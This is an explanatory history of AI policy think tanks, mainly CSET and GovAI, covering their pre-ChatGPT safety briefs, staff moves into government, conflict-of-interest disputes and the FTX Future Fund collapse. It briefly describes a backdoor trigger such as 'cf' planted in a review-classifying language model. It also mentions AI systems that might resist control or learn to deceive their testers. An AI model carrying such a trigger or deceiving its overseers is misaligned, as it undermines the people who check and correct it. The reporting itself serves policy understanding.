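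Assurance means people can understand a system, monitor it and step in. In another of Arnold and Toner's stories, software sends New York's ambulances to whichever hospitals have room. It works very well for two months, then on 1 January starts sending patients from all over the city to a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers notice but don't intervene, because the software's strange decisions have always turned out well. A clearer explanation on the screen might have helped them, but they also needed the confidence to overrule a machine that was usually right.

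CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* traced this three-part division to a 2018 post from DeepMind and to the topics of an Open Philanthropy research fellowship. The vocabulary that CSET taught officials therefore came partly from a leading AI company and partly from CSET's main funder. Nobody hid this, and the categories are sensible, but they present safety mainly as an engineering problem. The rights-minded institutes would have started with who gets hurt and who decided to use the system. Arnold and Toner's list of accidents that had already happened does include such harms, among them wrongful arrests after false face matches and a hospital algorithm biased against patients of colour.

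### Making accidents less likely

Arnold and Toner thought serious accidents would be more likely in five circumstances: when competitors are in a hurry, when many parts of a system depend on one another, when the system acts too fast for people to intervene, when its users are untrained or bored, and when many copies of it are in use. Their example of haste was Boeing's 737 MAX, which does not use machine learning. Boeing developed it under extreme time pressure to compete with an Airbus, and two crashed, killing hundreds of people.

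In their most alarming scenario, an American missile defence system mistakes a glare over the Bering Strait for missile launches and fires interceptors within seconds. Chinese radar picks up the interceptors, and Chinese commanders, who think they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike. Slowing the system down would give people time to check, but it could also mean missing a real missile. Even with better engineering advice, the military would have to accept one of these risks.

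They made four recommendations to the American government:

- Collect reports of AI accidents and near misses, as it already does for aviation, and consider making some reports compulsory.
- Pay for more research on AI safety.
- Have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, build a "National AI Testbed" where developers and agencies could stress-test their systems.
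- Work with allies on preventing accidents, and possibly with China, which faces the same risks.

These proposals remained useful because none depends on a particular kind of AI. An office that collects reports about driverless taxis can also collect them about chatbots. But a testbed needs good tests, and Arnold and Toner acknowledged that there was no accepted definition of safe AI and no standard way to test for accident risk. A government that had adopted all four proposals in 2021 would have had organizations to work on the problems ChatGPT raised two years later, but not solutions to them.

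The brief didn't prompt NIST's early work on AI risk either. In the defence act for 2021, Congress had already told the agency to write a framework for reducing such risks. Arnold and Toner pointed this out themselves, and were asking for more of the work that had already begun.

### A university building becomes a triceratops

AI systems can fail by accident, but people also attack them on purpose. Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, demonstrated such an attack with a photograph of Georgetown University's Healy Hall. A common image-recognition system, which had not been trained to recognise universities, was 85.8% sure that the photograph showed a castle. Lohn's program then changed the picture too slightly for a person to notice, and the system became 99.9% sure that it showed a triceratops.

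The program had a copy of the system, so it could calculate which small change to each pixel would make "triceratops" a more likely answer. It made those changes, kept each one below a fixed limit so that nobody would notice, and repeated the process. This took fewer than 20 lines of code and about a second to run. An attacker without a copy could still try the altered picture on other systems and would have a good chance of making them mislabel it, although it would be harder to make them label it a dinosaur.

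Lohn called this an evasion attack, because it exploits weaknesses in a finished system. In data poisoning, the attacker interferes earlier by changing the examples the system learns from. Other attacks extract secrets. For example, a medical program is often more confident about patients whose records were used to train it, so an attacker who studies its confidence may be able to tell that a particular person's records were among them.

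An update can usually repair ordinary software, but these weaknesses come from how the system learned, and researchers kept defeating one another's defences. Lohn therefore advised officials to assume that some part of a system would fail and to design the rest so that the failure didn't matter. For example, a few stickers can make a stop sign look like a speed limit sign to a car's camera, but the car may still stop safely if it also has lasers that detect crossing traffic. He also suggested that the United States might benefit from not attacking other countries' AI, since it had the most to lose if such attacks became normal.

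In *Poison in the Well* (June 2021), Lohn warned that an attacker who corrupted a shared dataset, model or code library could affect every product that used it. Google had cut its translation software from 500,000 lines of code to 500, largely by building on such shared resources, including a library of 2.5 million lines. In one experiment, attackers planted a trigger in a language model that judged whether reviews were positive or negative. Even after further training, the model behaved normally until a review contained an unusual letter combination such as "cf", and then it gave the verdict the attackers had chosen.

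Lohn wanted the government to keep trusted copies of the most important shared resources and to set up red teams, which attack their own side's systems to find flaws before attackers do. Of CSET's early safety advice, this probably applied best to chatbots, because thousands of companies now build products on a few large models. Lohn had used a language model to illustrate such dependence.

Later events have at least partly confirmed his warning about data. INSS (2026), an Israeli security think tank, describes how the Russia-linked Pravda network placed manipulated material in open sources, including some language editions of Wikipedia. AI developers may then collect it as training data, or a chatbot may find it when it looks something up.

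CSET was still working on these attacks when ChatGPT appeared. It had held a workshop on them with Stanford University in July 2022, and Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) published the results the following April in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*.

### Testing GPT-3 as a propagandist

CSET came closest to anticipating ChatGPT in May 2021, when it published a study of GPT-3, OpenAI's text-writing model. The researchers had free access to the model, which was not yet open to the public. In CSET's *Truth, Lies and Automation* they tried it on six jobs that people do in disinformation campaigns:

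| Job | What GPT-3 had to write | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a message | Many short posts on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human help |
| Develop a story | A medium-length article from a headline | Good, and more consistent after extra training |
| Slant the news | A real article rewritten to fit a chosen view | Reasonably good, in a small test |
| Start a rumour | New material in the style of QAnon, an American conspiracy theory | Convincing style, unknown effect on believers |
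| Divide people | Messages aimed at racial, religious or other groups | Credible within minutes, with human help; some used racist stereotypes |
| Persuade | Arguments about two foreign policy questions | Changed survey answers, with human help |

For the QAnon test, the researchers gave the model five sample posts, a few hashtags and the names of some American states. The model then wrote about Huma Abedin, an aide to Hillary Clinton whom they had not mentioned, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2021). It had evidently learned about the movement's usual villains from its training data.

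In the most striking test, which measured persuasion, GPT-3 wrote short statements for and against withdrawing the remaining American troops from Afghanistan, and for and against sanctions on China. The researchers chose which statements to use and showed them to people in a survey of about 1,700. The share of people who opposed the sanctions doubled after they read five messages against them.

That result is hard to interpret because a share can double from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%, which would mean very different things to a government. People also answer a survey about sanctions more casually than they vote. On social media, they would see the messages among many others, some of which would contradict them.

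The Next Web's *GPT-3’s ability to ‘write disinformation’ is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021) praised the research but objected to the coverage. It argued that GPT-3 produced a lot of gibberish, that its longer articles were nearly useless for deceiving people, and that its short posts worked only because humans picked the good ones. It added that a troll farm could have its own staff write lies more cheaply, or copy popular statements from a radical forum.

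People did select the best of the model's messages, as CSET had said. It was testing a team of people and a machine, and a propagandist can select messages too. Ben Buchanan, a co-author of the study, told Axios in *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) that the model's real power lay in scale, because it let an operator try many variants. An operator can pick the best of 50 posts in much less time than it takes to write 50.

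Later evidence weakened The Next Web's view of the longer articles. An experiment compared GPT-3's articles with six real articles on the same topics from covert foreign propaganda campaigns. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to report only the flattering results. American readers found GPT-3's articles nearly as persuasive as the real propaganda (Stanford HAI, 2024).

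In August 2021 Lohn listed the obstacles a propagandist still faced in using GPT-3. The model was too big for any single chip, and running it on a large scale cost more than a lone hacker could afford, though not more than a powerful state could. A propagandist would also need a great many social media accounts. Lohn saw very little hope of identifying machine-written posts from their text, so CSET advised going after the fake accounts that spread them. That advice was useful for 2023, when cost and access had largely stopped being obstacles but propagandists still needed accounts to post from.

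### Two reports from Britain

In February 2018 a large group of researchers, many of them at Oxford and Cambridge, published a survey of how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. They considered attacks on computers, physical attacks, such as those using drones, and political uses such as propaganda and surveillance. They asked policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and technical researchers to consider misuse before publishing. The survey appeared nearly three years before *Hacking AI* and brought together several subjects that CSET later covered in separate papers.

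*Future Proof*, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published in 2021, covered how Britain should prepare for extreme risks, including AI. Two GovAI researchers helped write its chapter on AI, whose proposals included that the government monitor progress in AI, bring in more people with technical training and keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. A minister could have acted on any of these without knowing what the next model would do. The second resembles Britain's recruitment of experts for its AI taskforce in 2023, but the resemblance proves little because wanting more experts is a common idea.

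### Did officials read any of it?

Journalists who write for officials covered this research. *Pentagon, Rivals to Play Cat and Mouse Game with AI* quoted Lohn's *Hacking AI* for readers interested in defence. Global Government Forum, which is aimed at civil servants, covered the GPT-3 study in *AI could scale up disinformation campaigns, researchers warn* (2021). In January 2022 a Navy lieutenant wrote about data poisoning for the U.S. Naval Institute, so the subject had reached serving officers by then, either through Lohn or through one of the many other people working on it.

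An article in the trade press is thin evidence that officials changed their plans, because it shows only that an editor expected them to be interested. CSET's claim that its disinformation research gave policymakers an 18-month head start is no stronger. Eighteen months is the time between the study's publication in May 2021 and the release of ChatGPT, which shows when the advice became available but not whether policymakers acted on it.

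### Narrow machines and a general chatbot

Even officials who had read everything would have found that it didn't fit ChatGPT well. Nearly all the machines in CSET's accident stories do one job, such as steering a taxi, running a power station or spotting missiles. This focus was reasonable in 2021. That December, Rudner and Toner wrote that the vast majority of systems in use did narrow, well-defined tasks, and that specification problems were unlikely to do much harm while this remained so. They thought machine learning would suit only tightly limited settings until researchers found better ways to convey complicated aims. A year later, OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public, and it would attempt almost any task people typed into it.

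They advised officials to ask what objective a system had been given and what perverse behaviour that objective might encourage. The answers are fairly clear for Amazon's hiring tool but much less clear for a chatbot, because one user wants a poem, another legal advice and a third help with a fraud.

But the same brief did explain learning from human feedback, an important part of how OpenAI trained ChatGPT, which would have helped officials who remembered it understand chatbots in 2023. In this method, people compare two attempts at a task and choose the better one, and the system learns to predict what they will prefer. Researchers had used hundreds of such judgments to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easier to recognise than to describe in an equation. Rudner and Toner warned that neither this method nor the others they discussed could guarantee good behaviour.

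The explainers contained much less about loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Arnold and Toner mentioned in one sentence that a system might resist control, either by design or because it had learned to during training. They illustrated only the first, with an autopilot that crashes a plane because a stabilising feature weakens the pilots' commands. Better design and training might prevent that accident, but would not obviously be enough for a system that had learned to deceive its testers.

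Leaving out loss of control probably made the papers easier to take seriously, because in 2021 a defence official could do something about a fragile targeting system but very little about a hypothetical superhuman one. GovAI's 2018 research agenda had raised loss of control, but it gave officials no tests they could run. Detailed proposals for testing and regulating frontier models mostly appeared only in 2023, and by that November loss of control was on the agenda of Britain's summit.

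## Where had the staff gone by 2023, and was that a conflict of interest?

CSET's papers on narrow AI systems quickly became outdated once ChatGPT appeared, but its researchers could learn about chatbots. Open Philanthropy had hoped CSET would prepare people for policy jobs, which was one of its original purposes. By the end of 2022, former CSET staff had held several of the White House jobs that dealt with technology and national security. GovAI's training programme was younger, and most of its trainees finished in 2023 or later.

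The moves into government also led critics to ask whether CSET's main donor, who had money in an AI company, had gained a say in the rules for such companies.

### From Georgetown to the White House

Jason Matheny took three White House jobs at once in 2021, according to CSET's *Former IARPA Head Lands Three New White House Tech Roles*. He became deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, coordinator for the same subject at the National Security Council, and a deputy director of the White House science office. He left in June 2022 and became head of RAND the next month, according to the 21st Century China Center's *Jason Matheny*, so he was no longer at the White House when ChatGPT came out.

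Tarun Chhabra became the council's senior director for technology and national security. CSET described his task as assessing America's competitive position in new technologies. Ben Buchanan, who had run CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, was a director at the council and later the White House special adviser on AI. He held that title when he spoke at CSIS's *International AI Policy* event in December 2024.

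Saif Khan was also a director at the council. According to the Institute for Progress's *Saif Khan*, he has advised the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party and the commerce secretary, for whom he coordinated AI policy. The House set up that committee in January 2023, so his work for it came too late to count as preparation.

CSET continued to support some people while they worked in government. Ryan Fedasiuk, lead author of *Harnessed Lightning*, advised the State Department on Chinese technology while on a CSET fellowship, according to CNAS's *Ryan Fedasiuk*. CSET said in 2021 that other staff were serving as fellows in Congress and the executive branch, but it didn't name them.

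Helen Toner stayed at CSET but joined OpenAI's board in September 2021. The board governed the non-profit that controlled the company, and its independent directors held no shares. Even so, a senior member of a think tank that studied AI companies now had duties to one of them. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, so she was hardly acting as a lobbyist for the company. He returned within days and she left the board.

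### GovAI's fellowship

GovAI's three-month fellowship began with four people and very little structure. Emma Bluemke, who ran GovAI's research management for about two years, built it into an organised programme with regular question sessions, careers advice and some practical policy work. Some fellows knew nothing about their subject when they started, according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2022 Wrap Up* (2022).

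The programme took 12 fellows in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 37 in 2024. The growth from the original four was probably less steep than it looks, because those four were a single group and the later figures cover whole years. GovAI also gave 13 people one-year research posts between the start of 2023 and the spring of 2024. In early 2023 it tried out an eight-week course for current and future American policy staff.

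GovAI says former fellows have taken jobs at Britain's AI Safety Institute, RAND, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At least one went to the AI Now Institute, which focuses more on rights. But GovAI doesn't say how many went to each place or how many left the field, so we can't work out how often the fellowship led to a policy job.

Lennart Heim is GovAI's best example. He arrived as a winter fellow with little experience, got a one-year post and then joined the staff. GovAI says that within two years policymakers were regularly asking for his advice on compute. By May 2024 he had left to lead a group at RAND. GovAI calls him "an advertisement" for its training, and he is a good one, though he is probably not typical of the people it trained. GovAI also says that one of its first research scholars now heads a major project at RAND. This is probably Heim too.

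Jade Leung, one of GovAI's early researchers at Oxford, went to OpenAI and later became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Safety Institute. Other GovAI staff joined AI companies, as Dafoe had done. Anne le Roux became chief of staff to Anthropic's president in early 2023, and Bluemke later joined Anthropic too. People also moved from AI companies to GovAI. Sam Manning, who studies AI's effect on jobs there, had done research at OpenAI.

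### Who was in post before 2023?

| Person | Think tank | Position by the end of 2022 | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | CSET | White House, then head of RAND | Also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust from September 2023 |
| Tarun Chhabra | CSET | National Security Council | |
| Ben Buchanan | CSET | White House | White House special adviser on AI |
| Saif Khan | CSET | National Security Council | House committee on the Chinese Communist Party; Commerce Department |
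| Helen Toner | CSET | Still at CSET; on OpenAI's board | Left the board in November 2023 |
| Allan Dafoe | GovAI | DeepMind | Director of frontier safety and governance there |
| Jade Leung | GovAI | OpenAI | Britain's AI Safety Institute |
| Anne le Roux | GovAI | Still at GovAI | Anthropic, early 2023 |
| Lennart Heim | GovAI | Still at GovAI | RAND, by May 2024 |
| Emma Bluemke | GovAI | Still at GovAI | Anthropic, by May 2024 |

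Staff who left CSET went mainly to the American government, early enough to learn how it worked before AI became urgent. Those who left GovAI early on went mainly to companies. GovAI had lent Markus Anderljung to the Cabinet Office in 2022, but it had to rely mostly on people still on its staff to help governments in 2023.

Matheny and his colleagues were already senior, or nearly so, when they came to CSET, so it would be odd to credit CSET with training Matheny. CSET gave them a couple of years to work on AI and chips together just before a new administration was hiring. Heim, by contrast, knew little about the field when he arrived at GovAI.

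### How a university can pay an official

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a federal agency borrow people from universities, state and local governments, and some non-profits. Congress mainly wanted to strengthen state and local governments, and at first federal experts went to help them. Within about five years, agencies were using the law to bring outsiders in, according to *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study by Stanford lawyers.

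The agency and the outside employer sign an agreement for up to two years, which the agency can extend by another two. The person remains an employee of the university or non-profit, and the agreement should guarantee them the same job or a similar one afterwards. An independent non-profit needs a federal agency to certify that it is eligible, but a university doesn't, which was another advantage of putting CSET at Georgetown.

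The two sides negotiate how to split the cost. According to *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, a guide from the US Office of Personnel Management, the agency may pay all, some or none of it. The side that benefits more should normally pay more.

Suppose a university pays a researcher $12,000 a month while she works at the White House. If the White House reimburses the university in full, taxpayers fund her work. If it reimburses nothing, the university funds her work, and a donor who supports her research centre may in effect be paying an official. A critic who knows only that a university is paying her can't tell which arrangement she has.

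Federal officials normally can't take a salary from anyone else for their government work. Cui and colleagues explain that the Office of Government Ethics treats cost-sharing under the Act as lawful because Congress specifically allowed it. The other ethics laws still apply to borrowed staff, and the most relevant one bars them from working on a particular matter in which they, their close family or their employer has a financial interest.

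The law is meant to prevent cases like one at the housing department. Between 2011 and 2014 a borrowed official ran the office that developed the department's public housing regulations. She was also deputy director of a non-profit that represented the organisations those regulations covered. The department's inspector general called this an "inherent conflict of interest".

University staff on full-time leave have more freedom and may help write general rules that affect their university. In any case, Georgetown had no obvious financial stake in chip exports. As Cui and colleagues describe it, the law covers the interests of an official's employer but not those of the employer's donors. Someone on loan from Georgetown could therefore comply with it fully while working on rules that affected a donor's investments. Much of the argument over CSET is about whether the law should allow this.

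In 2022, borrowed staff filled nearly one in eight positions at the National Science Foundation. But GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), a report by Congress's auditors, found that they made up less than 1% of the civilian workforce at four other agencies. Nobody has a reliable federal total, because agencies no longer have to send their agreements to the government's personnel office. The auditors advised that office to collect complete data, but the office disagreed.

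### What the Buchanan documents show

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes papers obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. According to the newspaper, Matheny used the Personnel Act to bring Buchanan into the White House from CSET. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

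On this evidence, the public, not Open Philanthropy, paid for Buchanan's work. That weakens the simplest version of the complaint, that a billionaire pays the people who write the rules.

The Examiner's larger argument is about the connections between Anthropic, Moskovitz and White House staff. Moskovitz, who funded CSET through Open Philanthropy, was a major investor when Anthropic raised its first $124 million in early 2021. Matheny and Buchanan joined the White House around then. Buchanan went on to work on the chip export controls, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such controls.

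Anthropic may well benefit from limits on its Chinese competitors. But a company's support for a policy in 2025 tells us very little about why officials adopted it in 2022. Khan had begun writing about chip controls in 2019, before Anthropic existed. (The Examiner also says that Trump rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports", but what he cancelled was the three-tier system, not the 2022 controls on China.)

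The papers cover only Buchanan's employment. They don't show that Moskovitz or Open Philanthropy gave him instructions, that he would have advised Biden differently if someone else had funded CSET, or how the government paid his former colleagues. ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory, says Khan held a visiting post there while he worked at the National Security Council. That would fit a similar arrangement, but ARLIS doesn't say who paid him.

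These moves raise a question about hiring. Matheny picked someone he had worked with, as people in new administrations often do, which helps explain why CSET's ideas spread so quickly. But people outside that circle had less chance of getting the job, and reimbursing Georgetown did not change that.

### The charge against the donors

Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported for Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The funding went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit co-founded by a former CSET researcher. Two and a half years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans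 in Congress and six with Democrats.

Bordelon also set out the foundation's ties to the companies:

- Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, said this was a grant for safety work and did not buy shares.
- Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, in 2016.
- Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the foundation's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. Levine said he had no financial interest in the company.
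- Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on laws in which their funders had a stake. One fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for companies that develop advanced AI. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on the plan, but said the senator made his own decisions. The fellow's move is the most direct link in Bordelon's article between a company, a donor and a specific piece of legislation.

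It is unclear whether the companies would have gained from licences. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench the few firms able to cope with it. Levine replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and leave smaller developers alone. They may both be right about different firms. A start-up with a modest model would need no licence, but a new company trying to catch up with OpenAI would need one and would be less able than OpenAI to afford the lawyers.

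The companies disagreed about licences. Altman had asked Congress for them, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed them because they looked "like picking winners". His opposition makes it seem unlikely that Open Philanthropy's network was lobbying for licences on Anthropic's behalf.

Lazzaro (2023) also criticized the foundation's openness, writing in Fortune's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that it was "covertly" wielding influence. That word is too strong, because Open Philanthropy publishes its grants and Bordelon found several of the fellows on a public website. But Jeff Alstott of RAND had shared his own licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff and then asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he made the request because the proposal was unfinished.

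### Senator Cruz's investigation

Republican senators had been asking about borrowed staff before Bordelon's article. In January 2023 Grassley (2023) wrote to the White House science office about staff on the payroll of the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit with ties to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

In July 2024, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the conflict-of-interest question about AI policy. He announced letters to four agencies in the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. President Biden's order on AI had required more than 100 actions. The government said it had met every deadline in the first 180 days, though it had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. Cruz suspected that borrowed staff had done much of the work.

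This was a reasonable thing to ask. In his letter to the Commerce Department, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) posted, he requested the name, job and written agreement of everyone working there under the Act. But before getting the answers, he claimed in the same letter that large AI companies "are influencing" the administration's policy "from the inside" to hold back competition. He relied on a New York Post article for his claim that Moskovitz was paying officials at the National Security Council and two departments. He didn't discuss whether the government reimbursed any of the employers, which one would need to know to judge whether there was a conflict of interest.

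Later in 2024 Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign organisations, including GovAI, had broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in America for foreign interests to register. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), he cited GovAI's lobbying of lawmakers and officials, the comments it had submitted and a conference it had helped to host in San Francisco. GovAI had listed much of its American policy work in its own annual report, including its comments to the Commerce Department. Cruz's request does not establish that GovAI broke the law.

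### How good are the replies?

Buchanan told the Examiner that he had taken leave from his professorship, "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. Neither the Examiner nor Bordelon identified a law that he or his CSET colleagues had broken. But if the law doesn't cover donors, complying with it doesn't settle the argument about them.

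Reimbursement is a better reply, because it means that CSET's donor was not subsidising Buchanan's government work. He might still have had reason to care what the donor thought, since he had a university job to go back to and his old centre there depended on Open Philanthropy's money. This is a much weaker pressure than a salary, and many academics who enter government have something similar.

Buchanan also pointed out that both Biden and Trump had used the Act to hire AI experts. The practice is therefore normal, though not necessarily wise, and it would be unfair to treat CSET's people as uniquely suspect. Grassley's complaint about Schmidt suggests that the problem, if it is one, is not limited to effective altruists.

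Moskovitz told Politico that he would put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. He would no longer profit from the stake himself, but the charity would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well.

The Examiner conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them. That was partly why Open Philanthropy had backed Matheny, so secret instructions are not needed to explain anything he did in office. But the donor still has considerable influence, because a foundation that decides which experts can spend several years studying a subject also affects which experts a president can find when he needs one. Critics who wanted Washington to concentrate on discrimination or privacy had fewer such experts to offer.

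Cui and colleagues defend borrowing staff because the government often can't recruit experts any other way, but they want department heads to approve some senior assignments and agencies to publish more about them. These changes would not have stopped Matheny from hiring Buchanan, but the public might have learned who was paying him in 2021, rather than from a newspaper in 2026.

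## What did the collapse of FTX's charity do to these groups?

In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried became the second very large donor, alongside Open Philanthropy. He had co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX three years earlier, and he provided most of the money for a new charity called the FTX Future Fund. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year and perhaps as much as $1 billion, according to Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*. The higher figure is almost ten times what Open Philanthropy had committed to CSET for seven years. The fund lasted less than nine months. FTX filed for bankruptcy 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

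### How the fund gave its money

The fund wanted ideas that could grow very large. Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M* reported that the fund listed 38 possible projects at launch, from AI ethics to a new university. The fund's staff chose some grants themselves and also held an open call, where they funded 4% of more than 1,700 applications.

The third method, regranting, was more unusual. The fund gave more than 100 outsiders budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars and let them recommend grants. Its staff checked the recommendations mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually decided within 72 hours. One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student, and proposed paying him to work on biosecurity policy. The fund agreed within a day, in time for him to choose this work over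 a law firm's offer.

In June 2022 the fund published its results so far on the EA Forum:

| Method | All grants and investments | Total | AI grants | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 | About $4 million |
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | 15 | $5 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

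(The fund did not publish the AI figures for staff grants, but they are what remains after subtracting the other two methods from the total. The sums don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

The fund's own staff had therefore made only one grant for AI, and it was far smaller than CSET's first grant. Most of the AI grants the fund published as examples were for technical research, prizes and students. The clearest policy grant among them was $1 million to the Federation of American Scientists, to support a researcher and an assistant working on skilled immigration and AI policy for three years.

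### From $20 million to $530 million

By 1 September the fund had awarded $160 million across all subjects, according to Kahn. This fits the June figures, since the fund said then that it would probably grant another $25 million soon.

The press later published a much larger figure for AI alone, but most of it was an investment in Anthropic. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeated a New York Times finding that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations. Of that, $500 million was for Anthropic in return for shares, as part of a $580 million funding round led by Bankman-Fried. According to the article, the remaining $30 million or so was money the Future Fund had earmarked for AI safety. That is $10 million more than in June, a plausible increase for a fund that was still making grants.

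The collapse cost AI safety and policy groups at most about $30 million in existing grants, some of which FTX had already paid, plus whatever the fund would have given later. Those later grants could have totaled far more, but nobody had promised them to any particular group.

### The second week of November

In early November the news site CoinDesk reported on the close ties between FTX and Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them all. Prosecutors later accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover Alameda's losses, and a jury convicted him of fraud.

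The Future Fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November. Several accounts give the date as Friday, but *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) had reported the resignations by 8 a.m. that day in New York. The team said it had "fundamental questions" about the honesty of the business that funded it, and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy on Friday.

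Grantees who had not been paid could no longer count on the money. Those who had been paid worried about clawbacks, in which the managers of a bankrupt company recover money it paid out before it failed, to share among its creditors. A charity that had already spent its grant on salaries might have to repay it from other funds, and one that still had the grant in the bank could not safely spend it.

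Within days of the collapse, Open Philanthropy said on the EA Forum that it had no money in FTX and would honour its existing commitments. But it paused most new grants for AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism for what it hoped would be about a month, though urgent grants could still go ahead. ChatGPT came out in the middle of this planned pause. Open Philanthropy expected to set a higher standard for grants afterwards, partly because more groups would be asking for money and partly because its own funds had shrunk with the fall in Meta's share price.

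Open Philanthropy then invited applications from FTX grantees in those three fields who had not been paid in full, or who had been paid but wanted to set the money aside for creditors. It warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of the applications, and it declined to promise to cover clawbacks. One reader explained that such a promise might backfire by encouraging lawsuits against grantees, such as penniless philosophy students, who would otherwise not be worth suing.

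Others disagreed about how many of the projects deserved rescue. Some said the people and ideas were as good as they had been a week earlier, so each remaining dollar should do more good now that there was less money. Their opponents replied that the weakest projects should close, perhaps with three months' money to help their staff find other work. Five months later, someone asked on the same page how many grants the call had produced and got no reply there.

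### Which groups lost money?

CSET was well protected, because Open Philanthropy had committed money to it until 2025.

GovAI's position was more complicated because it was legally housed within Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that served as its fiscal sponsor, holding its money and handling its administration. Effective Ventures did the same for several other projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the movement and had been awarded $13.9 million by the Future Fund.

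GovAI itself does not appear to have received any of the FTX money. FTX is not on the EA Forum's list of GovAI's donors. The list stops at July 2022, so it would miss a later grant, but GovAI's report for 2023 doesn't mention having to replace one. GovAI had $4.2 million in donations that year, slightly more than it spent, and by May 2024 it had 25 staff.

The collapse did take up some of GovAI's staff time. After Bankman-Fried's conviction, Effective Ventures decided to turn all its projects into separate organisations, partly because the events of the previous year had shown the drawbacks of keeping them together. GovAI had to set up its own legal entities in Britain and America during 2024, after the busiest months of 2023, and expected this to take "significant staff time". It thought independence would eventually make it easier to expand abroad.

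Smaller groups and individual researchers were more exposed:

- The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, had received $1.25 million. It decided to set the money aside, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Funding from FTX* (2022), which says this was easy because it had spent little of the grant and other donors were happy to fill the gap.
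- The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had received $6.5 million. In October 2023 FTX's new managers asked the court to help them find out more about the payments, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*.
- At least 20 researchers at leading universities had been awarded more than $100,000 each, on AI and other subjects. Some never got the money they were expecting, and others tried to repay it before a court could order them to, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023).

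The Alignment Research Center and the Center for AI Safety mainly do technical work, so these cases are weak evidence about policy groups. The Federation of American Scientists is the policy group most likely to have lost funding, but the fund's update doesn't show how much of the federation's $1 million had arrived.

Some groups had avoided the problem. The trustees of Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, turned down an offer from the fund after checking the donor. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small American group that was advising on federal AI standards, paid for its AI research with money from another donor, Gordon Irlam. GCRI's *2022 Annual Report* (2022) says it had enough in reserve to operate until early 2024. After the collapse, GCRI published a statement urging grantees to look into their funders.

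### How the claims ended

Effective Ventures' two charities paid the FTX bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, equal to all the money they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*. They used either FTX's own money or donations from people who had agreed to this use, so GovAI's other supporters did not unknowingly pay for the settlement.

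The Charity Commission regulates charities in England and Wales, so its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) gives only the British charity's share, about $4.25 million. The American charity must have paid the other $22.54 million.

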